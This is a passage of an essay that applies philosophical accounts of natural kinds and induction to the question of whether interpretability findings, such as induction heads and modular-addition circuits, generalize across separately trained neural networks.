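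What matters for Slater is that the properties are "cliquish". If Peg, Quinn, Ralph, Sarah and Tim always go about together, then seeing the first three at the mall is good evidence that Sarah and Tim are there too. It doesn't matter how long they stay. For a cluster $\phi = [P, Q, R, S, T]$ and many of its smaller groups of properties $\phi_i$, the condition is roughly

$$p \;\Box\!\!\rightarrow\; \big([\phi_i]x \Rightarrow [\phi]x\big).$$

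Here $[\phi]x$ means that $x$ has a good many of the properties in $\phi$, and the double arrow means that having the smaller group of properties makes this probable. The box and arrow mean that the link would still hold if $p$ were true. Slater requires this for each supposition $p$, and for chains of such suppositions, provided they are consistent with the laws of nature and the link itself, and relevant to the field of inquiry.

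He borrows an example of relevance from the philosopher Marc Lange. Anthropologists believed that everyone of entirely Native American descent had blood type O or A because the small group of ancestors who crossed from Siberia happened not to carry the type B variant. A slightly different winter twelve thousand years ago might have changed that. An emergency doctor can ignore this possibility, because the generalization would still hold if the ambulance had arrived sooner or later, or if the transfusion had contained something else as well. The same cluster can therefore be stable enough for medicine but not for the study of human evolution. A field can still be wrong about whether its clusters are stable in the ways it needs.

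Many philosophers think a kind supports induction only if something binds its properties together. In one argument for this view, which Slater takes from Christopher Peacocke, a roulette ball lands on red a hundred times running, and someone has watched the first fifty spins. It is true that all hundred spins land on red, but an observer who knows the wheel is fair isn't justified in inferring it from the first fifty. Slater replies that a fact can come about by luck and still be secure. If a clumsy archer won yesterday's tournament by a fluke, it will remain true that he won. This reply is weaker than it looks, because the tournament is over, whereas a new member of a kind is more like the next spin of the wheel. Martinez (2017), in *Stable Property Clusters and Their Grounds*, also argues against Slater on this point.

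Slater may be right that a kind can exist without a mechanism that holds its properties together. But a researcher who has studied only one network cannot observe whether the properties of its induction head occur together in other networks. They need to study more networks or have a reason to expect the same cluster in them, such as knowledge of a mechanism that produces it.

### Core properties and their effects

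Khalidi's account of natural kinds centres on causes but does not require a mechanism that keeps a cluster of properties stable. On his view, a natural kind has core properties that cause many others. Something belongs to the kind if it has those core properties, or enough of them when the core is a loose cluster.

The core of gold is its atomic number, 79 (the number of protons), and one of the few mass numbers that give a stable enough nucleus. These cause other properties of the atom, such as its radius and how easily it loses electrons. Under suitable conditions, very many such atoms together produce the metal's colour, density and melting point. Khalidi draws this as a network with arrows from the core to its direct effects and from those to further effects, with background conditions affecting the results along the way. A natural kind is a point in the network from which many arrows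 lead.

We can infer one property from another even when neither causes the other. For example, someone who notes the exact shade, lustre and malleability of a piece of gold can infer its melting point, because all these properties have a common cause. The inference fails when the visible properties have a different cause, as they do in iron pyrites, which looks like gold.

Kinds can differ in how many effects their core has and how reliably it produces them. Physicists characterize an electron by its charge, mass and spin. It has few other properties, but they follow strictly from these three. Tigers have many typical properties, but a change in the ecosystem can prevent some of them, such as hunting, from appearing.

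The account has trouble with things that are alike for no reason in their own make-up. Khalidi imagines a factory that makes identical plastic widgets at a billionaire's whim, each with a mass of exactly 1.123 kilograms, a length of 10.456 centimetres and the same distinctive shape. He grants that we could perhaps infer some of these properties from others, but he denies that widgets are a natural kind, because their properties neither cause one another nor jointly cause much else. He may be right about the term "natural kind", but someone who has measured one widget can predict the properties of the next very well, so projection doesn't require a causal core. Lemeire (2020), in *The causal structure of natural kinds*, argues that projection is only part of what makes kinds useful, so an account of why properties occur together leaves something out.

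### Likeness through copying

The widgets resemble one another because the factory made them all from one blueprint. The philosopher Ruth Millikan thinks the members of many kinds, including species, are alike for a similar reason. In *Historical Kinds and the "Special Sciences"* (1999), she distinguishes these historical kinds from what she calls eternal kinds, such as chemical substances. One pure sample of diethyl ether is enough to establish its boiling point, because every other sample has the same inner nature, wherever it came from. The members of a historical kind are alike because of their connections with one another. Usually they are copies of each other or of a common model, or the same continuing environment shaped them, or both.

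Her example is a car, the 1969 Plymouth Valiant. Similar workers built every Valiant to the same plan, with similar machines and materials. So someone who knows one Valiant can predict that another will have piston rings of the same size, that its fenders will rust before the rest of the body, and that its engine is unlikely to burn oil before 100,000 miles. Most of these generalizations have exceptions, because copying is imperfect and environments change. Some historical kinds, such as chairs, support only rough predictions. Chairs form a historical kind because people copied most of them from earlier chairs and built them for bodies of much the same shape.

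Membership in a historical kind depends on where a thing came from, so an exact duplicate of a cat on another planet would not be a cat if it shared no ancestor with ours. This might not matter to someone studying the duplicate's heart. Khalidi thinks Millikan exaggerates the contrast between historical and eternal kinds, since copying is a causal process. DNA molecules seem to belong to both sorts of kind, because chemical laws explain why their structure is stable and copying from a template explains why particular molecules have the same sequence.

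A more serious difficulty is that copying doesn't preserve everything. Slater notes that biological reproduction is inaccurate enough to supply the variation that evolution needs. A researcher who credits reproduction when offspring resemble their parents, but ignores it when they differ, can't use it to predict anything. The researcher needs to know which properties the process copies faithfully. For example, a buyer who has seen one Valiant has good reason to expect another to have the same piston rings, but not the same scratches.

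### The same function in different ways

A rule can also group things by the job they do, regardless of their make-up or origin. Thermostats and eyes seem to be such kinds. The philosopher Jerry Fodor argued that psychology and some other sciences have laws about kinds like these, even though the physical mechanism differs from case to case. Philosophers use the term multiple realization when different mechanisms do the same job.

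Grouping things by function is easy but allows few inferences. If a thing counts as a thermostat because it regulates temperature, then "thermostats regulate temperature" is true by definition. Inferring anything else about one thermostat from another requires a reason to think that things with this function are alike in other ways. Millikan compares such groupings to jade, a name for two minerals, nephrite and jadeite. They share many properties, but for different reasons, so when an inference from one to the other gives a true conclusion, it does so by luck.

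David Papineau and Graham Macdonald had suggested that natural selection or learning could explain why things with different mechanisms share a function, because each selects whatever works from the materials available. Millikan accepts that this is how fish, penguins, alligators and otters came to swim with similar motions, using different bones and muscles. She denies that it makes them alike in other ways, since frogs don't swim underwater as fish do.

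Millikan also warns against finding multiple realization everywhere. People's livers differ in size and number of cells, but we don't say they work in different ways. The interesting cases are mechanisms that run on different principles. She sees only one good argument that such cases are common within the human species, which is that people learn. They multiply in their heads by different methods and find different routes to New York, depending on what they happened to try or remember. A network's components also form through a kind of learning, so this argument gives some reason to suspect that networks might do one job in several ways.

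A well-known study of the crustacean stomach tested how much a circuit can vary while its output stays the same. In crabs and lobsters, a small group of neurons called the pyloric network drives stomach muscles in a repeating three-part rhythm. In 2004 the neuroscientists Astrid Prinz, Dirk Bucher and Eve Marder simulated this network as three model neurons and the connections between them. They combined several versions of each neuron with a range of strengths for each connection, which gave 20,250,000 circuits. About 4 million of these, or a fifth, produced a rhythm like the real one. About 450,000, or just over 2 per cent, also matched measurements from living lobsters on features such as the length of the cycle and the timing of each neuron's bursts. Some of these circuits had almost indistinguishable rhythms even though their neurons and connection strengths were very different.

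So the connection strengths measured in one lobster would be a poor guide to those in another, even if both had the same rhythm. The simulation shows what would be enough to produce the rhythm, but finding out how much real lobsters vary takes measurements on the animals. Nearly 98 per cent of the simulated circuits failed to match, so knowing what a circuit does can rule out a great many ways it might be built, even when more than one remains possible.

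All 20 million circuits also came from one wiring diagram. A researcher who wants to know which neuron drives which may therefore treat them as a single mechanism with adjustable settings. A researcher who wants to predict the effect of a drug that weakens a particular connection may have to divide the successful circuits into several kinds, because weakening that connection could stop the rhythm in some and barely affect it in others. As Craver argues, the grouping depends on the researcher's interests, but the drug's effect on a given circuit is the same however the circuits are grouped.

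### Descent and function

Biologists have long distinguished two ways in which parts of different animals can be the same. Homologous parts, such as a human arm, a bat's wing and a whale's flipper, descend from the same part in a common ancestor. Analogous parts have the same function but arose separately, as the wings of birds and insects did. Brigandt, in *Natural kinds in evolution and systematics*, treats homologues, like species, as natural kinds.

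The two relations support different inferences. An anatomist who knows only the human arm can predict that a bat's wing has one bone in its upper part and two in the next, but not that the bat can fly. Someone who knows how a bird's wing produces lift can predict something about the shape and motion of an insect's wing, because both have to produce lift in air, but would be wrong to expect bones in it.

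The same pair of parts can be homologous under one description and analogous under another. A bat's wing and a bird's wing are homologous as forelimbs, since both descend from the forelimb of a common ancestor, but analogous as wings, since that ancestor couldn't fly. A researcher has to say whether the claim is about forelimbs or about flight before asking whether a bird is a good source case for bats.

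Some networks descend from others. Developers often fine-tune a trained network, which means training it further on new text. The new network starts with the old one's parameters, so an induction head in it may well have come from the head in the same place in the original. Two networks trained from different seeds have no such connection, so if both have induction heads, each developed its own.

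### "Induction head" as a kind

Olsson and colleagues identify induction heads by a behavioural test, which makes "induction head" a functional kind, so the fact that a head passes is only weak evidence about how it is wired. If few arrangements of a transformer can pass the test, passing might still narrow the possibilities, as the rhythm did for the lobster circuits.

On Khalidi's account, the induction score looks more like the colour of gold than its atomic number. The natural candidate for the core is the wiring of the two-head circuit, which causes the high score, the raised probability of the right token, and the loss of performance when someone switches the head off. A head that scores well for another reason would be like pyrite, which has a similar colour to gold but isn't gold. Experiments would have to show whether there are many such heads.

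For Slater, induction heads are a kind if those properties reliably go together under the changes that matter to the people using the term. A developer working with one design might need the score on random tokens to stay linked to behaviour on ordinary prose when the seed changes. A researcher making claims about all transformers would need that link to hold under many more changes. Induction heads could therefore be a kind for the developer but not for the researcher.

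Boyd's account also requires an explanation of what keeps the properties together, and that explanation may lie at two levels. The wiring could explain why one head has the whole cluster, but explaining why many heads have it, in networks with nothing physically in common, requires looking outside any single network. Millikan makes a similar point about species, where the process that matters acts on the gene pool over time, not inside the individual animal. For networks, the obvious candidate is training on text that contains many repetitions, which would favor any head that learned to exploit them.

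Millikan's account gives the clearest answer for fine-tuned copies, whose heads can form a historical kind as Valiants do. Networks trained from different seeds are harder to classify. They may share a design, a body of text and a training program, all of which people copy from one project to the next. But unlike the plan for the Valiant, which specified its piston rings, a training program does not specify induction heads. If separately trained networks keep producing them, the heads are alike because of how such networks respond to a shared environment, and they may be alike in some properties but not others. To find out which, researchers have to choose the axes along which two heads should correspond, such as behaviour, wiring or position, and then compare heads across networks.

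## Deciding when two networks contain the same component

Researchers usually name an attention head by its place in the network, such as head 4 of layer 3. That label is little help in finding the same head in another network, because the order of heads within a layer is arbitrary. A layer adds up the outputs of its heads, so if two heads were swapped along with their weights, the network would compute the same thing. As Trott points out, we have no reason to expect the fourth head of a layer to do the same job in two networks, even if they share a design and training data. Layers do have a fixed order, and an induction head must be in a later layer than the head that leaves the trace. But this still allows many positions, and layer 3 may be near the end of one network and near the beginning of another.

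### Five axes of correspondence

Trott proposes five axes along which components of different networks might correspond, an approach he borrows from neurophysiology. Circuits differ between animals, but physiologists still generalize about cell types by comparing cells in several respects, including which genes they express, when they are active and what they connect to.

| Axis | What the components share | Example of a claim |
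|---|---|---|
| Functional | The job they do | Heads that do job X occur in all the networks studied |
| Developmental | When they form during training | Heads that do X form once each network has read two billion tokens |
| Positional | Their layer, counted from the start or as a fraction of the network's depth | Heads that do X are halfway through the layers of each network |
| Relational | How they interact with other components | Heads that do X are in the layer just after heads that do Y |
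| Configurational | Their place in the space of possible weights or activations | The weights of heads that do X always fall in one region of that space |

Trott thinks induction heads are promising on the first four, with position measured relative to the network's depth. He says they share their relation to an earlier head by definition, but this isn't true of heads identified only by their induction score.

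One objection is that two heads are the same if they have the same function. Trott agrees that function is probably the only axis on which two circuits must match for us to say they do the same job. He defends the other axes because they add information. For example, it is useful to know that two heads with the same function formed at different times, especially if another difference between the networks explains the delay. A match on several axes also makes it more plausible that the heads are alike in ways nobody has examined.

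The same components can match on one axis and differ on another. In Trott's experiment, heads that attend to the previous token formed at similar times in different networks but in different places. Wilam (2026), in *What, Where, and How*, found a similar pattern in two code-writing models, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B and DeepSeek-Coder-V1-6.7B. For each of 58 Python concepts and 57 Rust concepts, such as loops, Wilam wrote prompts that contained the concept and kept the neurons that were active on all of them. Wilam then removed those that were also active when the keyword appeared outside its proper role, for example in a comment. The fraction of neurons left measured how much of the circuitry was specific to the concept.

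The two models ranked the concepts fairly similarly by this fraction, with rank correlations of 0.64 for Python and 0.67 for Rust. But the fraction peaked around layers 17 to 19 in Qwen and layers 6 and 7 in DeepSeek. Wilam concludes that "are circuits universal?" has no single answer. Similar rankings also don't establish that the models share a component, since two models could use similar amounts of circuitry for loops and process them differently. The difference in layers may partly come from the measurement, because Wilam counted a neuron as active above the same fixed value in both models, and that value may be high for one model but ordinary for the other.

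### Adding numbers on a circle

The functional axis does not specify how finely to describe a function. Researchers have debated this most fully for networks that do modular addition, where numbers wrap around like hours on a clock. For example, 7 + 8 is 3 modulo 12. The network receives two numbers $a$ and $b$ and gives a score to every possible answer $c$.

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) reverse-engineered small transformers trained on this task. They found that the networks turned addition into rotation about a circle, and checked this by examining the weights and activations and by ablation. *The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) named this algorithm the clock. For 7 + 8, it works as follows.

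1. The network places the 12 numbers around a circle, 30 degrees apart. The number 7 is at 210 degrees, which is the point (−0.866, −0.5), and 8 is at 240 degrees, which is (−0.5, −0.866).
2. It adds the angles by multiplying coordinates and combining the products. The new horizontal coordinate is (−0.866)(−0.5) − (−0.5)(−0.866) = 0. The new vertical coordinate is (−0.5)(−0.5) + (−0.866)(−0.866) = 1.
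3. The result, (0, 1), is at 90 degrees, where the number 3 sits. The network scores each candidate by how close it is to this point, so 3 wins.

Zhong and colleagues found that some very similar networks seemed to use a different method, which begins with the same circle. They called it the pizza algorithm.

1. The network places 7 and 8 on the circle as before.
2. It averages the two points. Their midpoint is (−0.683, −0.683), which is inside the circle at an angle of 225 degrees.
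3. The midpoint of every pair that adds up to 3 lies on one line through the centre, at 45 degrees on one side and 225 on the other. The network has to find which answer's line the midpoint is on. The region closest to each line is a pair of opposite slices, hence the name.

In a simple version of the last step, the network takes the midpoint's coordinates $x$ and $y$ and computes $|x| - |y|$ and $(|x+y| - |x-y|)/\sqrt{2}$. For 7 + 8 these are 0 and 0.966, which again points at 3. The circuits in real networks are more complicated but also need only absolute values, which are easy to build from the standard parts of an MLP. The clock, by contrast, has to multiply one input by the other, which attention can do.

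The scores for each candidate $c$, with $w$ as the angle between neighbouring numbers, are

$$Q_{\text{clock}} = \cos\big(w(a+b-c)\big), \qquad Q_{\text{pizza}} = \left|\cos\frac{w(a-b)}{2}\right|\cos\big(w(a+b-c)\big).$$

The second formula is the first multiplied by a factor that depends on how far apart $a$ and $b$ are.

| Sum | Answer | Clock's result | Pizza's midpoint | Extra factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
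| 7 + 8 | 3 | (0, 1) | (−0.68, −0.68) | 0.97 |
| 0 + 3 | 3 | (0, 1) | (0.50, 0.50) | 0.71 |
| 4 + 11 | 3 | (0, 1) | (0.18, 0.18) | 0.26 |
| 1 + 7 | 8 | (−0.50, −0.87) | (0, 0) | 0 |
| 2 + 8 | 10 | (0.50, −0.87) | (0, 0) | 0 |

The clock treats all three sums that make 3 alike. The pizza's signal weakens as the two numbers move apart and disappears when they are directly opposite each other, so the pizza cannot distinguish 1 + 7 from 2 + 8, although the answers differ.

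Networks compensate for this by using several circles, each with the numbers in a different order, so that numbers opposite each other on one circle are closer together on another. Zhong and colleagues trained their networks on addition modulo 59. When they reduced a pizza network to one circle, it got 32.8 per cent of sums right, and with three circles it got 91.4 per cent. A clock network with three circles got every sum right.

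Zhong and colleagues had other evidence for two algorithms. In a pizza network, nudging the representation of $a$ should affect the scores in the same way as nudging that of $b$, but this is generally not true in a clock network. On a measure of this symmetry, one network scored 99 per cent and the other 33 per cent. The researchers also added a setting that varied attention from constant (0) to normal (1). Networks trained with the setting below some threshold mostly looked like pizzas, and those above it mostly looked like clocks. The threshold was higher in wider networks. So a small change in design seemed to produce a different algorithm for the same task.

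Only about a third of their one-layer transformers passed their test for a circular arrangement, and 6 to 12 per cent of the deeper ones did. The test was strict, since a network could fail by mixing two circles in one direction. Even so, the choice between clock and pizza applied to only a minority of the networks they trained.

### Whether the clock and the pizza are the same

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argue that both circuits carry out the same abstract algorithm. They compare it to a standard method for searching a network of connected points, which stays the same whether a programmer stores the points still to visit in a linked list or a queue.

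Their algorithm resembles the Chinese remainder theorem, which makes it possible to do a modular sum in smaller pieces. For example, 7 and 8 can be added modulo 12 by using remainders on division by 3 and by 4, since 12 is 3 × 4. The remainders of 7 and 8 on division by 3 are 1 and 2, which add up to 3 and so leave 0. On division by 4, the remainders are 3 and 0, which add up to 3. The answer is 3, the only number from 0 to 11 that leaves 0 on division by 3 and 3 on division by 4. Each remainder corresponds to a set of evenly spaced numbers, called a coset, and the answer is the one number in both sets.

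A prime number such as 59 has no smaller pieces of this kind. McCracken and colleagues found that networks do something close to it anyway. Many of their neurons respond to the input numbers in waves. A wave that goes through 15 cycles in 59 numbers repeats nearly, but not exactly, every four numbers. A neuron with this wave and its peak at 0 responds most to 0, then to 4 and 55, then to 8 and 51. These numbers form what McCracken and colleagues call an approximate coset. One such set leaves many candidates, but combining waves of several frequencies $f_1, \ldots, f_m$ gives each candidate a total score of

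$$h(c) = \sum_{\ell=1}^{m} \cos\left(\frac{2\pi f_\ell}{n}(c-a-b)\right),$$

where $n$ is the modulus. Every term equals 1 at the right answer. Wrong answers may do well on one wave, but they rarely do well on all of them. McCracken and colleagues prove that the number of frequencies needed for a comfortable margin grows only with the logarithm of $n$. The numbers of frequencies they found in trained networks fitted a logarithmic curve well.

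This work and that of Zhong and colleagues are partly about different things. The clock and the pizza are ways of handling a single frequency, while the approximate remainder algorithm describes how a whole network combines frequencies. A researcher can accept the remainder algorithm and still distinguish the clock from the pizza. McCracken and colleagues blame much of the confusion about universality on researchers who compare networks without stating the level of description. They point to the neuroscientist David Marr's three levels, which separate the problem a system solves, the procedure it uses and the physical parts that carry out the procedure.

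The abstract description is also fairly easy to satisfy. McCracken and colleagues prove that a neuron with a wave-like response is active only on an approximate coset, but they acknowledge that any such wave would meet their definition. Their finding that the neurons respond in waves at all, however, could have turned out false. They tested it by replacing neurons with fitted waves in networks of up to four layers, and the networks still answered every sum correctly over a wide range of training settings. A network that had memorized a table of sums would probably have failed that test.

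Some of the same researchers then questioned whether clock networks exist. In *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) grouped first-layer neurons by frequency and plotted each group's joint activity for every pair of inputs. If the network has already done the clock's multiplication by this layer, all pairs with the same sum should land on one point of a circle. In a pizza network, they should spread over a disc, as the midpoints do. The plots showed a disc for both kinds of network, including one that Zhong and colleagues had released as an example of a clock. The same held across hundreds of newly trained networks, and Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues conclude that the clock is possible in theory but does not arise naturally in practice.

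This disagreement is about facts, such as whether 0 + 3 and 4 + 11 land on the same point in the first layer, so choosing another level of description would not settle it. The conclusion is still broad for the evidence, which covers only addition modulo 59 and one set of training settings for each design. Networks that share a disc can also differ in other respects. The two kinds of attention produced slightly different distributions of neurons, and Zhong and colleagues' measure of symmetry had widely separated their two example networks.

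An MLP that receives the two numbers side by side, without adding them first, does look different, because it keeps all four coordinates. For 7 + 8 these are (−0.866, −0.5, −0.5, −0.866), and for 8 + 7 they are in a different order. The points for all pairs form a torus, the shape of a ring doughnut. Adding the first coordinate to the third and the second to the fourth gives (−1.366, −1.366) for both sums, which is twice the pizza's midpoint. The disc is therefore a projection of the torus, and Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues count both as members of one class.

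Their mathematics is right, but projecting the torus onto the disc loses information. The sums 1 + 7 and 2 + 8 are separate points on the torus, but both are at the centre of the disc. Someone can treat the disc and the torus as the same if they want to know what kind of structure to look for in the next network, but should treat them as different if they want to predict which sums will go wrong when a network loses some of its circles. As Craver argued about lumping and splitting, the facts don't determine which of these purposes to adopt.

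Two networks can also look different because of the tool used to analyse them. Networks can learn modular multiplication too, and earlier analyses suggested that they used a different, messier algorithm that involved every frequency. According to *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026), a workshop paper on a one-layer transformer that multiplies modulo 113, the mess came from analysing multiplication with a mathematical tool suited to addition. Multiplying powers of the same number means adding their exponents. Modulo 7, for example, every number from 1 to 6 is a power of 3. Since 2 is $3^2$ and 6 is $3^3$, their product is $3^5$, which is 5. When the analysis reorders the numbers by their exponents, it shows that the network uses a few clear frequencies, much as it would for addition.

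### Networks that combine permutations

Modular addition is a group operation. A group is a set of actions in which any two combine to make another member of the set and each can be undone. The turns of a clock hand form a group, and so do all the ways of shuffling five cards. In *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023), Bilal Chughtai, Lawrence Chan and Neel Nanda studied universality using networks trained on such operations. The waves that worked for modular addition were specific to that task. According to McCracken and colleagues, Chughtai and his coauthors proposed that networks represent each member of a group as a matrix, a square table of numbers, and combine members by multiplying their matrices. This would cover both addition and shuffles.

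Dashiell Stander and colleagues then examined networks trained on shuffles under identical conditions and explained them differently, using cosets. McCracken and colleagues think this refutes the claim that the matrix algorithm is universal. In 2024 Wilson Wu and colleagues made another attempt to explain such networks in *Towards a Unified and Verified Understanding of Group-Operation Networks*.

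Two explanations of this kind can be hard to tell apart. Suppose one shuffle moves the first card to second place and another moves whatever is in second place to third. Done in that order, they move the first card to third place, whatever happens to the other cards. All the shuffles that move the first card to second place form a coset, so a network could work out where each card ends up by checking which cosets the two shuffles belong to. It could also represent each shuffle as a matrix, with a 1 in row 2, column 1 if the first card goes to second place and a 0 there otherwise. Multiplying two such matrices involves exactly the same checks, so in this case "multiplies matrices" and "combines cosets" describe the same calculation.

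The explanations overlap only partly, because a group has other matrix representations whose entries do not correspond to single cosets, and a network that multiplied those would be doing something else. Researchers need a prediction on which the explanations differ, such as what the network's neurons will respond to, to decide between them. A claim that two networks contain the same component also depends on how each network was analysed. The matrix explanation seemed to apply to both addition and shuffling until another team reanalysed the networks trained on shuffles.

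McCracken and colleagues propose that networks use approximate cosets in both tasks, and they conjecture that networks trained on any group will do the same. They tested this only on modular addition and rely on Stander and colleagues for shuffles. Most groups lie between these extremes, and McCracken and colleagues did not examine them.

### Strong and weak universality

The universality hypothesis is that similar networks trained on similar data form similar features and circuits. In its strong version, they form the same ones, so a catalogue made from one network would apply to others. In its weak version, general principles govern what forms, but the particular features and circuits vary. Chris Olah and colleagues, in a passage quoted by Trott, write that if the strongest version is true, researchers could draw up something like a periodic table of features. If the hypothesis is mostly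 false, researchers would have to concentrate on a few important models and hope that developers stop changing them every year. Olah and colleagues add that the truth might lie in between, with some lessons transferring and researchers having to learn the rest afresh.

The evidence from modular addition supports a weak version. The frequencies in McCracken and colleagues' algorithm are set by chance, so a list of the frequencies in one network would be a poor guide to the next. But a researcher examining a new network trained on addition modulo 59 would know to look for neurons with wave-like responses and could expect a small number of frequencies, without knowing which frequencies they would be or which neurons would carry them.

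A weak version is useful only if it excludes something. Almost no discovery could contradict the claim that networks form circuits that suit their task. McCracken and colleagues' claim is better because it gives a number of frequencies that other researchers can check, but that count depends on the network's design. MLPs with only one hidden layer that receive each number as a separate input, with no learned representation, use every possible frequency (29 for modulus 59). Adding a learned representation or another layer reduces this to a handful, and McCracken and colleagues do not know why.

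### Features that match after a rotation

Researchers can also treat two networks as the same up to a specified transformation. These transformations include swapping heads within a layer, which changes the weights but not what the network computes, and rotation. Suppose a second network places the 12 numbers on the same circle but turned by 30 degrees, so its 7 is where the first network has its 8. If every later part of the second network is adjusted for the turn, its answers will be the same. But anyone who uses the first network's circle to read the second will mistake each number for the next one up until they turn the circle back.

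McCann (2026), in *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, proposes that separately trained transformers differ by a rotation. The preprint studies a two-layer transformer that checks sequences of brackets, and nine seeds of EleutherAI's small language model Pythia-70m. McCann trained a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a network's activity into a large set of features, on one seed and applied it to another. The autoencoder reconstructed the second network's activity less accurately than always guessing the average would have. McCann then used one batch of activity from both networks to find the single rotation that best aligned them. After this rotation, the autoencoder worked almost as well on the second network as on the first.

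The rotations were large and statistically indistinguishable from random ones. If this is right, a list of numbers that represents something in one seed will mean nothing in another until someone finds the rotation between the two seeds. On Trott's configurational axis, the seeds' heads or features would share no region, although the distances and angles between features would be similar.

A researcher who allows enough transformations can make any two networks match, so it matters how much freedom a rotation gives. In the 512 dimensions of Pythia-70m, a rotation has about 130,000 adjustable numbers, but it must keep every distance and angle unchanged. Another reason the result needs independent replication is that McCann also found that the features' directions matched closely across seeds before any rotation, as earlier comparisons of sparse autoencoders had reported. The two findings are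 hard to reconcile, because a random rotation in so many dimensions should leave few directions close to any feature in the original set. McCann did not test models of 10 billion parameters or more.

### Whether a network has one true decomposition

If each network had a single correct division into parts, two networks would share a component when it appeared in both divisions. Much interpretability research seems to assume that such a division exists. Sharkey and colleagues describe the aim as carving networks at their joints, and others write of finding the true features. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) question this assumption in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*.

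Williams and colleagues discuss a problem called feature splitting. Depending on how researchers set up a sparse autoencoder, it can return a few broad features or many narrow ones, such as one feature for birds or separate ones for ducks, gulls and owls. Researchers have no agreed basis for preferring one set. Those who believe a network has one true decomposition take this as a sign that they have not found it yet, but Williams and colleagues think there may not be one. Biologists explain a heart by its chambers, a chamber by its cells and a cell by its molecules, and none of these explanations is the only mechanistic one. Which decomposition of a network is most useful depends on whether someone wants to control its output, understand how it generalizes or detect deception.

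Williams and colleagues recommend explanatory pluralism, the view that understanding a system often takes several overlapping models made for different purposes. They would judge a decomposition by how well it supports causal understanding, prediction and intervention. Pluralism partly fits the case of modular addition, because descriptions of the same network by its neurons, by its circles and by how it combines remainders can all be true.

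Pluralism does not remove every conflict, though. The clock and the pizza are rival accounts at one level, and they disagree about where the first layer places 0 + 3 and 4 + 11. A researcher who keeps both accounts of one circuit because each has been useful would be wrong about one of them. Williams and colleagues can accept this, since a false account will eventually make bad predictions. But they then need a way to tell compatible decompositions from competing ones, and usefulness for a particular purpose does not provide one.

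Someone who believes in privileged decompositions can also point to how well some of them work. If researchers choose a division in order to steer a network, and it later helps them predict errors they had not considered, it seems to reflect how the network is organized. The same goes for a division shared by networks trained from independent seeds. This supports ranking decompositions, but it doesn't show that there is a single best one, because divisions at several levels could pass both tests.

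If researchers may divide each network in whatever way suits their purpose, two networks can appear to share a component only because someone divided both with that component in mind. Feature splitting could also make similar networks look different, for example if analysis found a single "bird" feature in one network and separate "duck", "gull" and "owl" features in the other. Researchers can guard against both errors by fixing the level of description and the allowed transformations before they examine the second network. If they choose these afterwards, they can keep removing detail until the two networks match.

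## Finding a reason to expect other cases to be alike

In *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast*, the philosopher Nelson Goodman used an invented colour word to show that a run of favourable cases cannot be enough to justify expecting the next case to be alike. If a researcher has settled what counts as an induction head and has found one in each of ten networks, those ten cases alone are therefore not enough reason to expect one in the eleventh.

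Every emerald examined so far has been green. Suppose "grue" describes anything that is green and examined before some future date, such as the first day of 2030, or blue and not examined before then. Every emerald examined so far is then grue as well as green. If only the instances mattered, they would support "all emeralds are grue" as strongly as "all emeralds are green". But if all emeralds are grue, an emerald first dug up in 2031 has to be blue, not green.

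Ordinary words cause the same problem as the artificial word "grue". If the ten networks all learned mostly from English text, they are instances of both "transformers have induction heads" and "transformers trained on English have induction heads". Only the first generalization predicts induction heads in a transformer trained on sheet music, and studying the ten networks more closely will not show which generalization to project.

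Goodman's own answer was to prefer words that people have often projected in the past, as they have "green" but not "grue". This gives the right verdict on emeralds, but it is hard to see why a word's history should be a guide to unexamined stones. It also helps little in a young field, where terms such as "attention head" have hardly any history.

### Facts that license an induction

The philosopher John Norton thinks the search for a general rule of good induction was a mistake because no such rule exists. According to his material theory of induction, an induction is justified by some fact about its subject matter.

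One of Norton's examples is Marie Curie's work on radium chloride. From about a tenth of a gram, she inferred the crystal form of radium chloride everywhere. Her sample was also in Paris, but she did not infer that all radium chloride is in Paris. In his view, the difference is that crystallographers had already found that each crystalline substance generally has one characteristic form, while no similar fact connects substances with cities. Some substances crystallize in more than one form, so a chemist who relies on this finding also knows one way the inference could fail.

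Norton sums up his view as "All induction is local." Mill had also held that each induction depends on a specific premise, but unlike Norton, he kept the uniformity of nature as an ultimate premise. Critics object that the local facts themselves rest on earlier inductions, which seems to start a regress. Norton replies that inductions in a mature science support one another, like the stones of an arch. *Does the Dome Defeat the Material Theory of Induction?* (Peden 2021) discusses Richard Dawid's objection that some inductions are reasonable even though no local fact supports them. Dawid adapts one of Norton's thought experiments, in which Newton's laws allow a ball resting on top of a dome to start rolling at any moment without a cause.

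Dawid's objection matters less to someone generalizing about axons or networks, because some local facts are available in these cases. The practical difficulty is finding a fact relevant to the trait in question and judging how strongly it supports the inference.

### How much one case can show

A simple calculation shows how much depends on such facts. Suppose a kind is either uniform or varied in some trait. If it is uniform, all members or none have the trait, with equal probability. If it is varied, every proportion of members with the trait is equally likely. Let $u$ be the probability that the kind is uniform, before anyone examines a member. A researcher then examines one member and finds the trait.

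1. This finding does not change $u$. The first member had an even chance of having the trait whether the kind was uniform or varied, so the result favours neither.
2. If the kind is uniform, the next member is certain to have the trait.
3. If the kind is varied, the finding makes high proportions likelier than low ones. The chance that the next member has the trait rises from 1/2 to $\int_0^1 \theta^2\,d\theta \big/ \int_0^1 \theta\,d\theta = 2/3$, where $\theta$ is the proportion.

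The overall chance that the next member has the trait is therefore

$$P = u + (1-u)\cdot\frac{2}{3}.$$

This is 0.97 if $u$ was 0.9, and 0.70 if $u$ was 0.1. Researchers in both situations have the same single observation, so the difference comes entirely from what they had reason to believe beforehand. The same method gives the figures for larger samples in which every member has the trait.

| Members examined | Next has it ($u$ = 0.9) | All have it ($u$ = 0.9) | Next has it ($u$ = 0.1) | All have it ($u$ = 0.1) |
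|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.97 | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.10 |
| 3 | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.84 | 0.18 |
| 20 | over 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.54 |

One case from a kind that is probably uniform supports the universal claim better (0.90) than twenty cases from a kind that is probably varied (0.54). This is Mill's contrast between the chemist and the crows. The table also shows that twenty cases can make someone nearly sure about the next member even when the claim about all members is only slightly more likely to be true than false.

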